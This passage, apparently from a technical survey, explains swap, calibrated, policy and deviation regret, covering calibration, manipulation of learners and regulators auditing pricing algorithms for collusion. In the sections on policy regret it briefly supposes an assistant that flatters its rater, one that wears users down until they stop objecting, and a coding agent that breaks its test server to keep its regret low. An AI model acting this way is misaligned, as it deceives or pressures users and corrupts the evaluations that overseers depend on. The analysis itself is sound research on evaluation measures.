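The number of actions is often large. In poker, for example, each complete plan for the game counts as one action. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) describes newer algorithms that depend much less on $N$, but need a number of rounds exponential in $1/\varepsilon$ to bring swap regret down to $\varepsilon$ per round. Halving the target then roughly squares the number of rounds. Lower bounds show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable when the actions have no structure. If $d$ numbers are enough to describe how each action affects payoffs, the paper's own algorithm needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d+3)/2}$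 rounds, however many actions there are.

Low swap regret can also lower the learner's payoff. Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, simulated a game in which two players receive a payoff only if they choose the same option. One option gives the first player 1 and the second 0.1, and the other option does the reverse. Two Hedge players averaged 0.49 and 0.58 per round over 1,000 rounds. When one of them used the Blum–Mansour algorithm instead, it averaged 0.36 and its Hedge opponent 0.70. Blum–Mansour divides the feedback among its copies of a base algorithm, so each copy learns more slowly, and the Hedge player settled on the option that was better for it before the Blum–Mansour player could do the same. Raising the slower player's learning rate almost closed the gap, to 0.55 against 0.53.

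The direction of the effect depends on the game. In a first-price auction against a Hedge bidder, switching from Hedge to the Blum–Mansour algorithm raised a bidder's average payoff from 0.07 to 0.11, even with the same learning rate.

### Calibration and correlated equilibrium

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 20 per cent of the days for which they announced a 20 per cent chance, and likewise for every other probability they announce. Calibration is a case of low swap regret, where the forecaster's action is the announced probability and the payoff is minus the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day.

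Suppose it rains on 40 of the 100 days with a 20 per cent forecast. Announcing 40 per cent on all 100 days would have lowered the total squared error from 28 to 24, so this forecast contributes 4 to swap regret. It also contributes 4 to the usual measure of calibration error, which is the number of days, 100, times the squared gap between the forecast, 0.2, and the observed frequency, 0.4. Fishelson and colleagues prove that swap regret and this calibration error are always equal.

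The weather example also shows how undemanding the standard can be. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, even if they know which days will be wet.

When several learners play against each other, their regrets determine what kind of joint behaviour they reach. A mediator could draw a combination of actions at random and privately recommend one action to each player. The distribution of these draws is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, even after taking into account what the recommendation reveals about the others. A traffic light works this way. A *coarse* correlated equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by committing to one fixed action before seeing the recommendation.

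The record of a repeated game can serve as the mediator's list of combinations. The record is then a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has swap regret, and a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has external regret.

Hartline's example uses rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −6 for a tie. Suppose the players alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors, so each averages zero. Always playing rock would also average zero, and always playing paper or scissors would do worse because it would tie every second round, so neither player has external regret. But whenever a player chooses paper, the opponent chooses scissors, and rock would have won. Replacing paper with rock would gain 2 points every second round, so each player has a swap regret of 1 per round.

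These results are about the whole record. The players' current behaviour need not settle down, and may cycle forever.

Park and Ozdaglar train models on regret-loss with swap regret in place of external regret. For a small model with one attention layer and several attention heads, they prove that this objective has a stationary point that reproduces the Blum–Mansour algorithm. Each head acts as one of the copies, using a rule equivalent to Hedge, and the output solves the equation in step 3 above.

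Models at this stationary point would reach correlated equilibria when they played each other, while models at the corresponding point of the external-regret objective would reach only coarse correlated equilibria. The proof doesn't show that training reaches either point, and it covers a single attention layer, which is far simpler than a language model.

### Manipulation of a learner

Swap regret also determines whether a strategic opponent can exploit a learner. Suppose one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, possibly a random one, and the other player makes the best reply. The most the leader can earn this way is its Stackelberg value. Against a no-regret learner, a leader can always get about this much by playing the same strategy in every round, since the learner eventually finds the best reply. A leader that changes its behaviour over time can sometimes get more.

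Hartline demonstrates this with a game like the following. The leader chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but no fixed strategy earns it more than 0. If it plays Down more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, which gives the leader $-2$ per round. If it plays Up with probability $p$ between 1/2 and 10/11, the best reply is Right, and the leader averages $2 - 4p$, which is at most 0. If it plays Up with probability above 10/11, the best reply is Left, which gives the leader 0.

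Now suppose the learner picks whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. Hedge does much the same but shifts probability gradually. Theorists call learners "mean-based" if they rarely play an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below the best. The leader plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. In the first half, the learner plays Left and collects 50 points. When the leader switches, Left starts to lose a point per round, but its total takes 50 rounds to fall to zero. The learner then moves to Right and stays there, because Mid lost 500 points in the first half and takes the whole second half to regain them. The leader earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 900 in total.

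The learner ends with a total of zero. Always choosing Mid or always choosing Right would also have given zero, and always choosing Left would have lost 450 points, so the learner's external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because Mid would have earned 1 point in each of the 450 rounds in which the learner played Right.

A learner with low swap regret would not fall for this. In the Blum–Mansour algorithm, the copy responsible for Right weights each round by the probability of playing Right. The leader plays Down in nearly all the rounds that carry much weight, so Mid soon looks better than Right to that copy.

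For the general argument, we group the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner has no swap regret, its action in each group is a best reply to the leader's average behaviour in that group. The leader could have committed to that average behaviour from the start, so it earns at most its Stackelberg value in each group, and therefore overall.

Real learners have some regret, and the leader's extra gain per round is then at most a constant times the learner's swap regret per round, but the constant can be large. Hartline describes a game in which the leader earns 1 if the learner picks Left, while the learner gains only a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ by picking Right. If the learner tolerates a regret of $r$ per round, the leader can gain up to $r/\varepsilon$ per round. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a regret of 0.01 is enough for the leader to gain the full 1 per round. Low swap regret is therefore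 weak protection when the opponent has much more at stake than the learner.

In other games, the learner loses a lot when manipulated. Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that if a buyer uses a mean-based algorithm, the seller can set prices over time to take the entire value of the trade.

### Private information and several learners

The protection against manipulation applies to games with two players, finitely many actions and no private information. In Bayesian games, where players have private information, and in extensive-form games, where they move several times in sequence, an action becomes a plan for every situation that might arise. It is then unclear which plan the agent was following. Suppose an agent accepts half of the offers in each of two situations. It might be alternating between "accept in both" and "reject in both", or between "accept only in the first" and "accept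 only in the second". A deviation could replace each of these plans with a different one, so the amount of regret depends on which pair of plans we use to describe the behaviour.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues propose *profile swap regret* for such games. The average record of play can be split in different ways into parts, each with one strategy for the learner and one for the opponent. Each split gives a total for what the learner would have gained by making the best reply in each part, and profile swap regret is the smallest such total. A learner is safe from manipulation exactly when this quantity grows more slowly than $T$, and the researchers give an efficient algorithm that keeps it to the order of $\sqrt{T}$. But calculating it from a given record is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games, so, as in *Chasing Ghosts*, a learner can keep its regret low although nobody can feasibly measure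 it.

Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that a strategic player facing several learners may be able to manipulate them jointly even if none of them has swap regret. An example is a marketplace owner dealing with many sellers' pricing algorithms. The sellers randomise independently within each round, but their choices can become correlated over many rounds, and the owner may not be able to produce the same pattern with a fixed strategy. In that case, the argument for a single learner no longer holds.

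Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent joint manipulation if all the learners use them. In every round, the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. No efficient method for computing one is known in general, and Collina and colleagues prove that any efficient way to prevent joint manipulation while keeping external regret low would provide such a method.

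### Auditing prices for collusion

The most fully developed use of regret as a test for misconduct is an audit of pricing algorithms. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that simulated sellers using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, usually settled on prices above the competitive level, even though they could not communicate. US courts generally require evidence of an express agreement to hold sellers liable for collusion, and these algorithms never make one. A neural network's source code reveals little about its behaviour, and an algorithm can behave well in a regulator's simulation but badly in the market, just as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road.

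Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose to test the records of a seller's actual prices instead. They reason that a seller who makes roughly the best reply to its market is not colluding. A colluding seller, by contrast, keeps its price high even when a lower one would immediately earn more, and this shows up as regret. Their measure, *calibrated regret*, is swap regret per round with prices as the actions:

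$$R(c) = \max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_t}\Bigl[(\sigma(p)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p)) - (p-c)\,x_t(p)\Bigr].$$

Here $p$ is a price, $c$ is the seller's cost per unit, $x_t(p)$ is the demand at price $p$ in round $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the distribution from which the seller drew its price. The rule $\sigma$ replaces each price with another. A business hotel can charge more during the week and still pass the test, because each price only has to be good for the days when the hotel charges it. The seller can also pass the test no matter what its competitors do.

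External regret would be too lenient. In one example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers' valuations of each product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but the second seller charges 0.66. The first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at less than 0.5, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. The first seller earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn with the best single price, so it has no external regret. But it would earn about 0.013 more per buyer if it replaced 0.66 with 0.60, and calibrated regret reveals this.

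Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that the problem doesn't depend on inside knowledge of this kind. They construct a market in which one seller manipulates a mean-based competitor into setting high prices for a constant fraction of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, and each seller's external regret per round goes to zero, so both would pass an audit based on external regret. Calibrated regret can't vanish for both, because their record would then have to be a correlated equilibrium.

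#### What the auditor knows and what the seller must log

The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost. *Plausible* regret is the lowest calibrated regret over the range of costs the auditor considers possible, so the seller gets the benefit of the doubt.

The auditor also doesn't know how much the seller would have sold at other prices, so the seller has to log, for every round, the price it posted, the quantity it sold and the probability it gave each possible price. From these records, the auditor estimates demand at every price the seller might have posted, the same way EXP3 estimates payoffs.

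The 2024 audit works only if the seller gives every price some probability in every round. A seller that doesn't can add a small amount of random pricing, which slightly reduces its profit. The 2025 audit drops this requirement by using *pessimistic* regret, the highest calibrated regret consistent with the record. For a price the seller would never have posted, the auditor assumes that demand equals demand at the nearest lower price the seller might have posted. This is the most it could be, because demand can't rise when the price rises. If there is no such lower price, the auditor assumes the highest possible demand. The auditor still resolves uncertainty about the seller's cost in the seller's favour.

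Finally, the auditor adds a margin of error and compares the result with a threshold. For $k$ price levels, a highest price of $\bar p$, a target regret of $r$ and an error probability of $\alpha$, the audit is reliable if

$$T \;\ge\; 2\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\,\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^{2},$$

where $\underline{\pi}$ is the smallest positive probability that the seller gives to any price. A seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most $r$ then passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and a seller whose pessimistic regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost fails with at least that probability.

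With ten prices up to a dollar, a target of one cent, an error probability of 5 per cent and a smallest probability of 1 per cent, the formula requires about 170 billion rounds. Raising the target to five cents and the smallest probability to 5 per cent reduces this to about 290 million. That many rounds are enough even in the worst case, and fewer may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

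#### How high prices can pass

The 2025 paper also tests what happens when the auditor knows little about costs. In each of 100 runs, two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 used Q-learning for a million rounds. In most runs they ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium.

At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012 per round, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was only about 0.003. The seller would therefore have been flagged by an auditor who knew its cost but passed by one who considered 0.3 possible. This is because, against a competitor charging 0.65, a price of 0.60 is the best reply for a seller with a cost of about 0.26. The high price did not result from a misreported cost, since the experimenters gave the algorithm its true cost and it found the price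 by itself.

This comparison leaves out the margin of error. For sellers that explore as little as these did, the paper's formula gives a margin of more than a hundred times the highest price after a million rounds, so no seller in the simulation could have passed the full audit, whatever its behaviour. The problem shown by the experiment would therefore remain even with enough data, and the sample requirement is a separate obstacle.

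Auditors can narrow the range of costs by investigating the market, or require vendors of pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led to lower prices, as the 2024 paper acknowledges. The same weakness lets the forecaster announce 30 per cent every day.

Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion either, because a seller with a poor algorithm can also have high regret. Hartline and co-authors accept this because good algorithms are easy to obtain, so a regulator can reasonably require every seller to use one. The audit can therefore work as a rule of conduct, but it can't show why a seller's prices were too high. It also covers only what the seller's program actually did, so a program that flips a coin to decide whether to collude will pass if the coin comes up for honest pricing.

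### Sellers that avoid dominated actions

A regulator could instead ask which kinds of algorithm are safe to use. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) consider learners that eventually almost never play an action if some other action has done better in nearly every round so far. Hedge meets this modest requirement, and so does every learner with low internal regret. Low external regret alone isn't enough, since Nisan and Zerah construct a pair of learners that have it and still reach arbitrarily high prices.

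One result concerns a market with two identical sellers, where a price cut attracts some but not all of the competitor's customers. If both sellers avoid dominated actions, their prices end up almost always within two price steps of the competitive level. The proof eliminates prices in stages. Some prices are a bad choice whatever the other seller charges, so both sellers learn to avoid them. Other prices then become bad choices against those that remain, and this continues until only prices close to the competitive level are left.

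The result holds only if both sellers are of this type. Two Hedge sellers would compete, but a seller with a mean-based algorithm can still end up with high prices if its competitor plans ahead, as in the manipulation described above.

Nisan and Zerah explain that Q-learning falls outside the class because it counts future profits. It can learn that a price cut earns more today but leads to a price war, and so keep its price high. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulations also remembered the previous round's prices, but memory alone doesn't rule out membership in the class, because a learner that runs a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each remembered situation still avoids dominated actions. Nisan and Zerah expect their theorem not to apply to sufficiently clever agents, because these can also take future profits into account. They add that the same foresight makes cooperation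 possible where people would want it.

Such a seller has high swap regret, because swap regret holds the competitor's prices fixed and counts every missed price cut as a loss. If a price cut would have led to the price war, keeping the price high may have been more profitable. Hartline, Long and Zhang therefore regard learners that minimise policy regret, which takes the competitor's response into account, as a collusion risk in their own right.

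## Policy regret: comparison when the world responds to the agent

Unlike external and swap regret, policy regret lets the world respond to the comparator from the first round.

To write this down, let the payoff in round $t$ depend on everything the agent has done so far, so that it becomes $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$. External regret $R_T$ and policy regret $P_T$ are then

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T &= \max_b\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},b) - r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\bigr],\\
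P_T &= \max_b\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[r_t(b,\dots,b) - r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

The two lines differ only in the history before the comparator's action $b$, which is the agent's in the first line and the comparator's own in the second.

Theorists call the world an "adversary" because their guarantees must hold for its worst possible behaviour, though it may be a market or a user with no hostile intent. An adversary is adaptive if its behaviour depends on the agent's past actions and oblivious if it does not, as when the agent forecasts the weather. The two measures are equal when the adversary is oblivious.

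### The prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move.

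An agent that always defects scores 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, or 104 in total. If we replay the opponent's moves (one cooperation and 99 defections), always cooperating scores only 3 points, so the agent has no external regret. It has no swap regret either, because defecting scored more than cooperating in every round. But an agent that actually cooperated throughout would have scored 300.

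| Behaviour | Score | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Cooperate, then defect in the last round | 302 | 198 | −2 |

The agent with the lowest score has the lowest external regret. Its policy regret is 196 against the best fixed action and 198 against the best possible sequence of moves, which scores 302.

Poland and Hutter (2005) use the same game in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* to show that minimising short-term regret can be a bad idea. A standard learner that chooses between "always cooperate" and "always defect" compares them one round at a time. Defecting gives a higher reward in any single round, so the learner never discovers that cooperating gives a higher reward in the long run.

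### Lowering regret by worsening the comparator

An agent can lower its external regret by worsening the comparator's score, which Arora and colleagues describe as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". The agent that always defects does this because its defections turn the opponent hostile, and cooperation then earns nothing.

The same thing could happen with human raters. Suppose a rater scores an assistant's answers from 0 to 10. After a candid answer, the rater gives the next one 8 if it is candid and 9 if it is flattering. After a flattering answer, the rater expects more of the same and gives 6 for flattery but 2 for candour. An assistant that always flatters gets about 6 per answer and has no external regret, while one that is always candid gets 8 and has an external regret of 1 per answer. If an evaluator showed the flattered rater a candid answer, the rater would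 give it 2, and flattery would seem to have been right. But the flatterer's policy regret is about 2 per answer.

If a coding agent breaks its test server, every later submission fails whatever it contains, so the agent's external regret stops growing. Its policy regret keeps growing, because an agent that had left the server alone would still be passing tests. External regret is therefore a poor training objective and a poor audit measure wherever the agent can influence its users, raters or tests. The regret-loss that Park, Liu and colleagues used to train language models avoids this problem only because the trainer fixes the sequences of losses in advance.

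A comparator that depends on the agent's history can also make a good agent look bad. Suppose a seller with one item receives a bid of one cent, and a second bid, of one dollar, arrives only if the seller accepts the first. Accepting is the best policy, but it earns a hundredth of the hindsight optimum, which treats the same two bids as fixed and sells for a dollar. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026) proves that in some two-period problems every policy earns an arbitrarily small fraction of this kind of optimum. It therefore defines regret by letting the bids respond to each policy separately.

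### One move that decides everything

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with a world in which the first action determines all later rewards. For any learner, let $y$ be the action it is most likely to choose in the first round, and let $p$ be the probability that it does. The first round gives a reward of 1 for any action. Each later round gives 0 if the first action was $y$ and 1 otherwise. Over $T$ rounds, the learner's total reward is on average $p(T-1)$ lower than if it had always played some action other than $y$.

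With ten actions, $p$ is at least 0.1 however the learner randomises its first move. Policy regret is therefore at least 100 after 1,001 rounds, whatever the learner does afterwards. External regret is zero, because all actions give the same reward in any given round.

Standard algorithms can also fail in worlds without such a trap. Suppose the adversary runs its own copy of EXP3, the bandit algorithm described earlier, on the agent's record. In each round, it assigns every action a loss equal to the probability that its copy gives that action. If the agent also uses EXP3, its probabilities even out, and with ten actions it loses about 0.1 per round indefinitely. An agent that stuck to any one action would soon lose almost nothing per round, because the adversary's copy would learn to avoid that action.

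### Adversaries with a short memory

Arora and colleagues obtain a guarantee by limiting the adversary's memory. An adversary is $m$-memory-bounded if the payoff in each round depends only on the current action and the $m$ actions before it, so the effect of any mistake disappears after $m$ rounds. Tit-for-tat has $m = 1$, and so does a fee for switching actions.

Their method, mini-batching, turns an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret:

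1. Divide the rounds into batches of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$.
2. At the start of each batch, let the bandit algorithm choose an action, and play it for the whole batch.
3. At the end of the batch, give the algorithm the average payoff, as if only one round had passed.

With batches of ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a batch of cooperation averages 3 points per round after a batch of cooperation and 2.7 after a batch of defection. A batch of defection averages 1.4 after cooperation and 1 after defection. Cooperation now earns more whichever move filled the previous batch, so the algorithm learns to cooperate.

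The cost of this method has three parts. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, it contributes $\tau R(T/\tau)$, because it makes $T/\tau$ choices that each last $\tau$ rounds. The first $m$ rounds of each batch still reflect the previous action, which costs at most $m$ per batch. An incomplete last batch costs at most $\tau$. Together,

$$P_T \;\le\; \tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau.$$

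For EXP3, $R(J)$ is proportional to $\sqrt J$, so the first term grows like $\sqrt{\tau T}$. Longer batches increase this term but reduce the second, and the sum is smallest when the batch length is proportional to $T^{1/3}$. Policy regret then grows like $T^{2/3}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ for external regret.

With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and $m = 1$, Arora and colleagues' bound is about 43,000 for a million rounds, or 0.043 per round. For 100 rounds, the bound is 92, which guarantees very little because the largest possible regret is 100. Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that no bandit algorithm can improve on the $T^{2/3}$ rate in general, even if the adversary uses its memory only to penalize the agent for switching actions.

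Mini-batching also works for versions of internal and swap regret that apply a replacement rule to the agent's whole history. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent that always defects against tit-for-tat has a policy swap regret of 196, calculated by replacing every defection with cooperation and letting tit-for-tat respond.

Poland and Hutter's algorithm follows each strategy for longer and longer periods, which eventually outlast any fixed memory. They tested it in the game of chicken, where each player wants the other to give in and both do badly if neither does. Against an opponent that gave in after a fixed number of consecutive defections, the algorithm learned to defect most of the time, however large that number was.

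Policy regret counts this as success because committing to defection earns more. An assistant that wore its users down until they stopped objecting could also have low policy regret, if its reward didn't account for the pressure. An agent can't lower its policy regret by making the alternatives worse, but it can lower it through any influence on people that raises its own score.

### Games between learners

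Low policy regret does not guarantee low external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs worlds where no agent can have both. In the simplest one, the agent chooses between A and B each round. If its previous two choices were both A, choosing A again gives a reward of 1/2 and choosing B gives 1. Otherwise, both choices give 0.

Always playing A earns 1/2 per round, the best possible long-run average. But its external regret is also 1/2 per round, because B would have earned 1 each time. To avoid external regret, the agent has to play B almost every time it has just played A twice. It must then play A twice for no reward before it can earn anything again, so it earns at most about 1/3 per round and has a policy regret of at least 1/6 per round.

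This conflict doesn't arise when both players learn slowly. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call an algorithm stable if changing the opponent's last $m$ moves hardly changes the algorithm's next choice. Hedge and EXP3 are stable when their learning rates are small enough. If both players use stable algorithms with low external regret, both also have low policy regret, because a replay is almost accurate when the opponent barely reacts to recent moves. Tit-for-tat is not stable, since its next move depends entirely on the agent's last one.

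However, this result concerns a narrower version of policy regret, where the comparator replaces only the agent's last $m$ moves before each round. Consider again the game in which two players score only if they choose the same option. One option pays the first player 1 and the second 0.1, and the other pays the reverse. Suppose two Hedge players have settled on the option that pays the first player 0.1. If the first player had always chosen the other option, its opponent would eventually have followed, since 0.1 is more than 0. The first player's policy regret over the whole game is therefore almost 0.9 per round. The narrower version is close to zero, because changing a few recent moves wouldn't have made a slow opponent switch.

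Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, criticise the stability assumption for excluding opponents that respond to recent play. They also object that the comparator can only repeat one action. Their alternative, repeated policy regret, allows comparator strategies that react to the history of the game and change over time. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever and have sublinear repeated policy regret, though each player's external regret grows linearly. Two players who minimise external regret end up defecting and earn a third as much as the tit-for-tat players.

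Such a strong comparator makes the guarantee harder to achieve. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) defines a similar measure, adaptive regret, which compares a player's results with those it would have had by following the best strategy on a list from the start of the game. Liu and colleagues prove that without limits on memory, this regret is linear in the worst case. For sublinear regret, the comparator must not change its strategy too fast, and both the comparator and the opponent must have imperfect memories.

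Limiting how many rounds a player remembers isn't enough, because players can use their own actions to store information. For example, an opponent could defect whenever either player defected in the previous round. This opponent remembers only one round, but a single defection by the agent makes it defect forever. Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of earlier rounds on a player's choices to fade exponentially. Under this condition, they give algorithms that minimise repeated policy regret or a simpler approximation to it. In experiments with games such as stag hunt, where both players do best if they trust each other, these algorithms led to more cooperation and higher payoffs.

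### Policy regret with hidden information

In many settings, the agent sees only part of what is happening. A self-driving car, for example, can't see the intentions of human drivers, who also adapt to how it drives. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) proves that policy regret can still grow as slowly as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, when the opponent's behaviour in each episode can depend on the agent's last $m$ policies.

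The algorithm keeps every model of the world and the opponent that fits the data reasonably well, and selects the policy that would do best under the most favourable of these models. It runs the policy for $m-1$ episodes without recording data, so that the opponent can adjust, and then collects data for at most 2 episodes the first time, 4 the second, 8 the third and so on. If the data contradict the model that led to the policy, the algorithm drops the policy early. Without this test, it could keep running one bad policy for a constant fraction of all episodes.

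This rate is better than $T^{2/3}$ because the assumptions are stronger. In the 2012 setting, payoffs can change arbitrarily from round to round. Arora assumes that the rules of the world and the opponent's way of responding stay fixed, so everything the agent learns remains useful. The opponent's response must also vary smoothly with the agent's policy, and the agent's observations must reveal enough about the hidden state.

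The opponent's memory can fade gradually instead of stopping after $m$ episodes. If the opponent keeps 90 per cent of its previous impression after each episode, then in a run of 10,000 episodes the agent needs about a hundred unrecorded episodes after every change of policy.

Arora also proves a matching lower bound, but with an opponent that never reacts. So $\sqrt T$ regret is unavoidable for learning in general, but it remains open how much the opponent's memory must increase regret. Finding the best policy is computationally hard even when the agent knows the rules, so the algorithm is impractical except in small or specially structured problems, and the result is mainly about how much experience an agent needs.

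### Language agents that write their own notes

Some language agents learn without changing their model weights. They reflect on feedback, write instructions for themselves and reuse them in later tasks. Ordinary regret is hard to apply to these agents because each one creates its own options as it works. Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks before it writes a useful instruction. An evaluator could replay the log with that instruction available from the first task and find a large regret, but no agent could have had the instruction before doing the work that produced it.

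In *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) solve this by making every comparator a complete procedure that decides when to reflect, what to write and which instruction to follow. Counterfactual regret is the agent's expected total loss over all its tasks, minus the lowest expected total loss among the comparators.

Each comparator starts from the beginning and builds its own history. It faces the same environment and scoring as the agent but can't use the agent's notes. It must also be within the same budget after every task, counting failed attempts at reflection. Otherwise, a comparator could look better only because it used more resources.

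The theorems give conditions under which regret per task goes to zero. One condition is that the agent writes useful instructions reliably enough. If each attempt has at least a 20 per cent chance of producing a useful instruction, whatever happened before, the chance that ten attempts all fail is at most 11 per cent. The loss from missing instructions is then at most the number of tasks spent waiting for them, plus the number of remaining tasks multiplied by the sum of this failure probability and any shortfall in the instructions' quality.

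In one example that Li and colleagues construct, an agent has regret of at most about 27 over 110 tasks and at most about 270 over 10,100 tasks. An agent that never reflects fails every task. The proofs are checked in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, but Li and colleagues don't test any real language agent. Anyone applying the guarantee to a particular agent has to show that it meets the conditions.

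### Estimating a history that never happened

The main disadvantage of policy regret is that an evaluator usually can't calculate it from a record of what happened. Suppose an agent defected 100 times against an opponent that cooperated once and then defected 99 times. If the opponent was playing tit-for-tat, the agent's policy regret is 196. If the opponent had planned to defect from the second round whatever the agent did, the policy regret is zero. The record and the external regret are the same in both cases.

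Even full feedback about the alternatives may not be enough. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* points out that a strategy's payoff in the agent's current situation can differ from the payoff it would be getting if the agent had followed it from the start. An agent that has already made an enemy can't expect the rewards that a consistently friendly player would be receiving.

The most direct solution is to reset the world and run the alternative from the beginning. This is practical for a coding agent in a sandbox, where the evaluator can restore the files, clear the agent's memory and repeat the tasks. People can't be reset, but a company could split its users into groups and give each group a different assistant throughout. This requires a group for every comparator, and it fails if users in different groups influence each other.

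A simulator avoids these drawbacks, but the estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts responses to behaviour that may never have occurred. In the example with the 100 defections, the designer would have to decide how the opponent responds to cooperation, which the record does not show.

The other option is to assume that the effects of past actions soon fade, as in mini-batching, and to try the alternative for a while. The estimate will be wrong if those effects last longer than assumed. Suppose the flattered rater needs 30 candid answers in a row before their scores recover from 2 to 8. An evaluator who tries only ten will conclude that candour earns 2 and that the assistant was right to flatter. A trial of 300 answers would average 7.4, close to the true value.

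All three methods need some way to recreate, model or approximate a fresh start. An agent that learns continually in a world nobody can reset may never have one, so Bowling and Elelimy begin their comparison from the situations the agent actually reached.

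## Deviation regret: evaluation of agents that never stop learning

Deviation regret measures how much an agent would have gained by changing its behaviour in some systematic way, starting from each situation it reached. Bowling and Elelimy propose it for continual learning, which *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) describes as the setting where the best agents never stop learning. Developers usually train a policy, freeze it and then test it. A continual learner has no final policy to test, so Bowling and Elelimy treat all its past experience as training and all its future experience as testing. Their longer version of the paper (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) adds worked examples, proofs and an experiment.

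### The trouble with expected return

Without resets, nobody can estimate a continual learner's expected return. A single long run is enough to calculate its long-run average reward, but that average is a fair measure only if the agent can always get back to the better parts of its world.

Elelimy and colleagues give an example in which average reward can't show which agent learns better. An agent's first action is either Left, which leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock, or Right, which leads to endless games of Go against a strong but fallible opponent. The agent knows nothing about either option when it chooses. A mediocre learner that goes left will have a higher average reward than an excellent one that goes right and eventually wins most of its games.

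*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) disputes part of this case, arguing that an agent can be a continual learner even in a world that satisfies conditions like ergodicity, which means roughly that the starting point doesn't matter in the long run. If so, average reward is a bad measure when the agent can make choices it can't undo, and the need for endless learning doesn't make it one by itself.

### History processes and the formula

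Bowling and Elelimy model the world as a *history process*. A history $h$ is the full sequence of actions and observations so far, and an environment $e$ is any rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given a history and an action. This definition does not require situations to recur. The agent condenses its history into an internal state, and its learning rule $\sigma$ chooses a policy at each timestep based on the history.

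After a history $h$, the rest of an agent's interaction with an environment $e$ is itself an interaction with an environment, $e_h(h',a) = e(h\cdot h',a)$, where $h\cdot h'$ is $h$ followed by $h'$. An agent therefore faces a sequence of environments that depend partly on its own actions. Bowling and Elelimy ask how well it is adapted to each of them.

A deviation $\phi$ turns any policy into another policy. It might change the action in one state, shift the weights of a neural network, or substitute the same fixed policy every time. The deviation regret for $\phi$ is

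$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[G_t \mid \phi(\sigma), h_{t-1}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[G_t \mid \sigma, h_{t-1}\bigr]\Bigr), \qquad G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{\,i-t}R_i .$$

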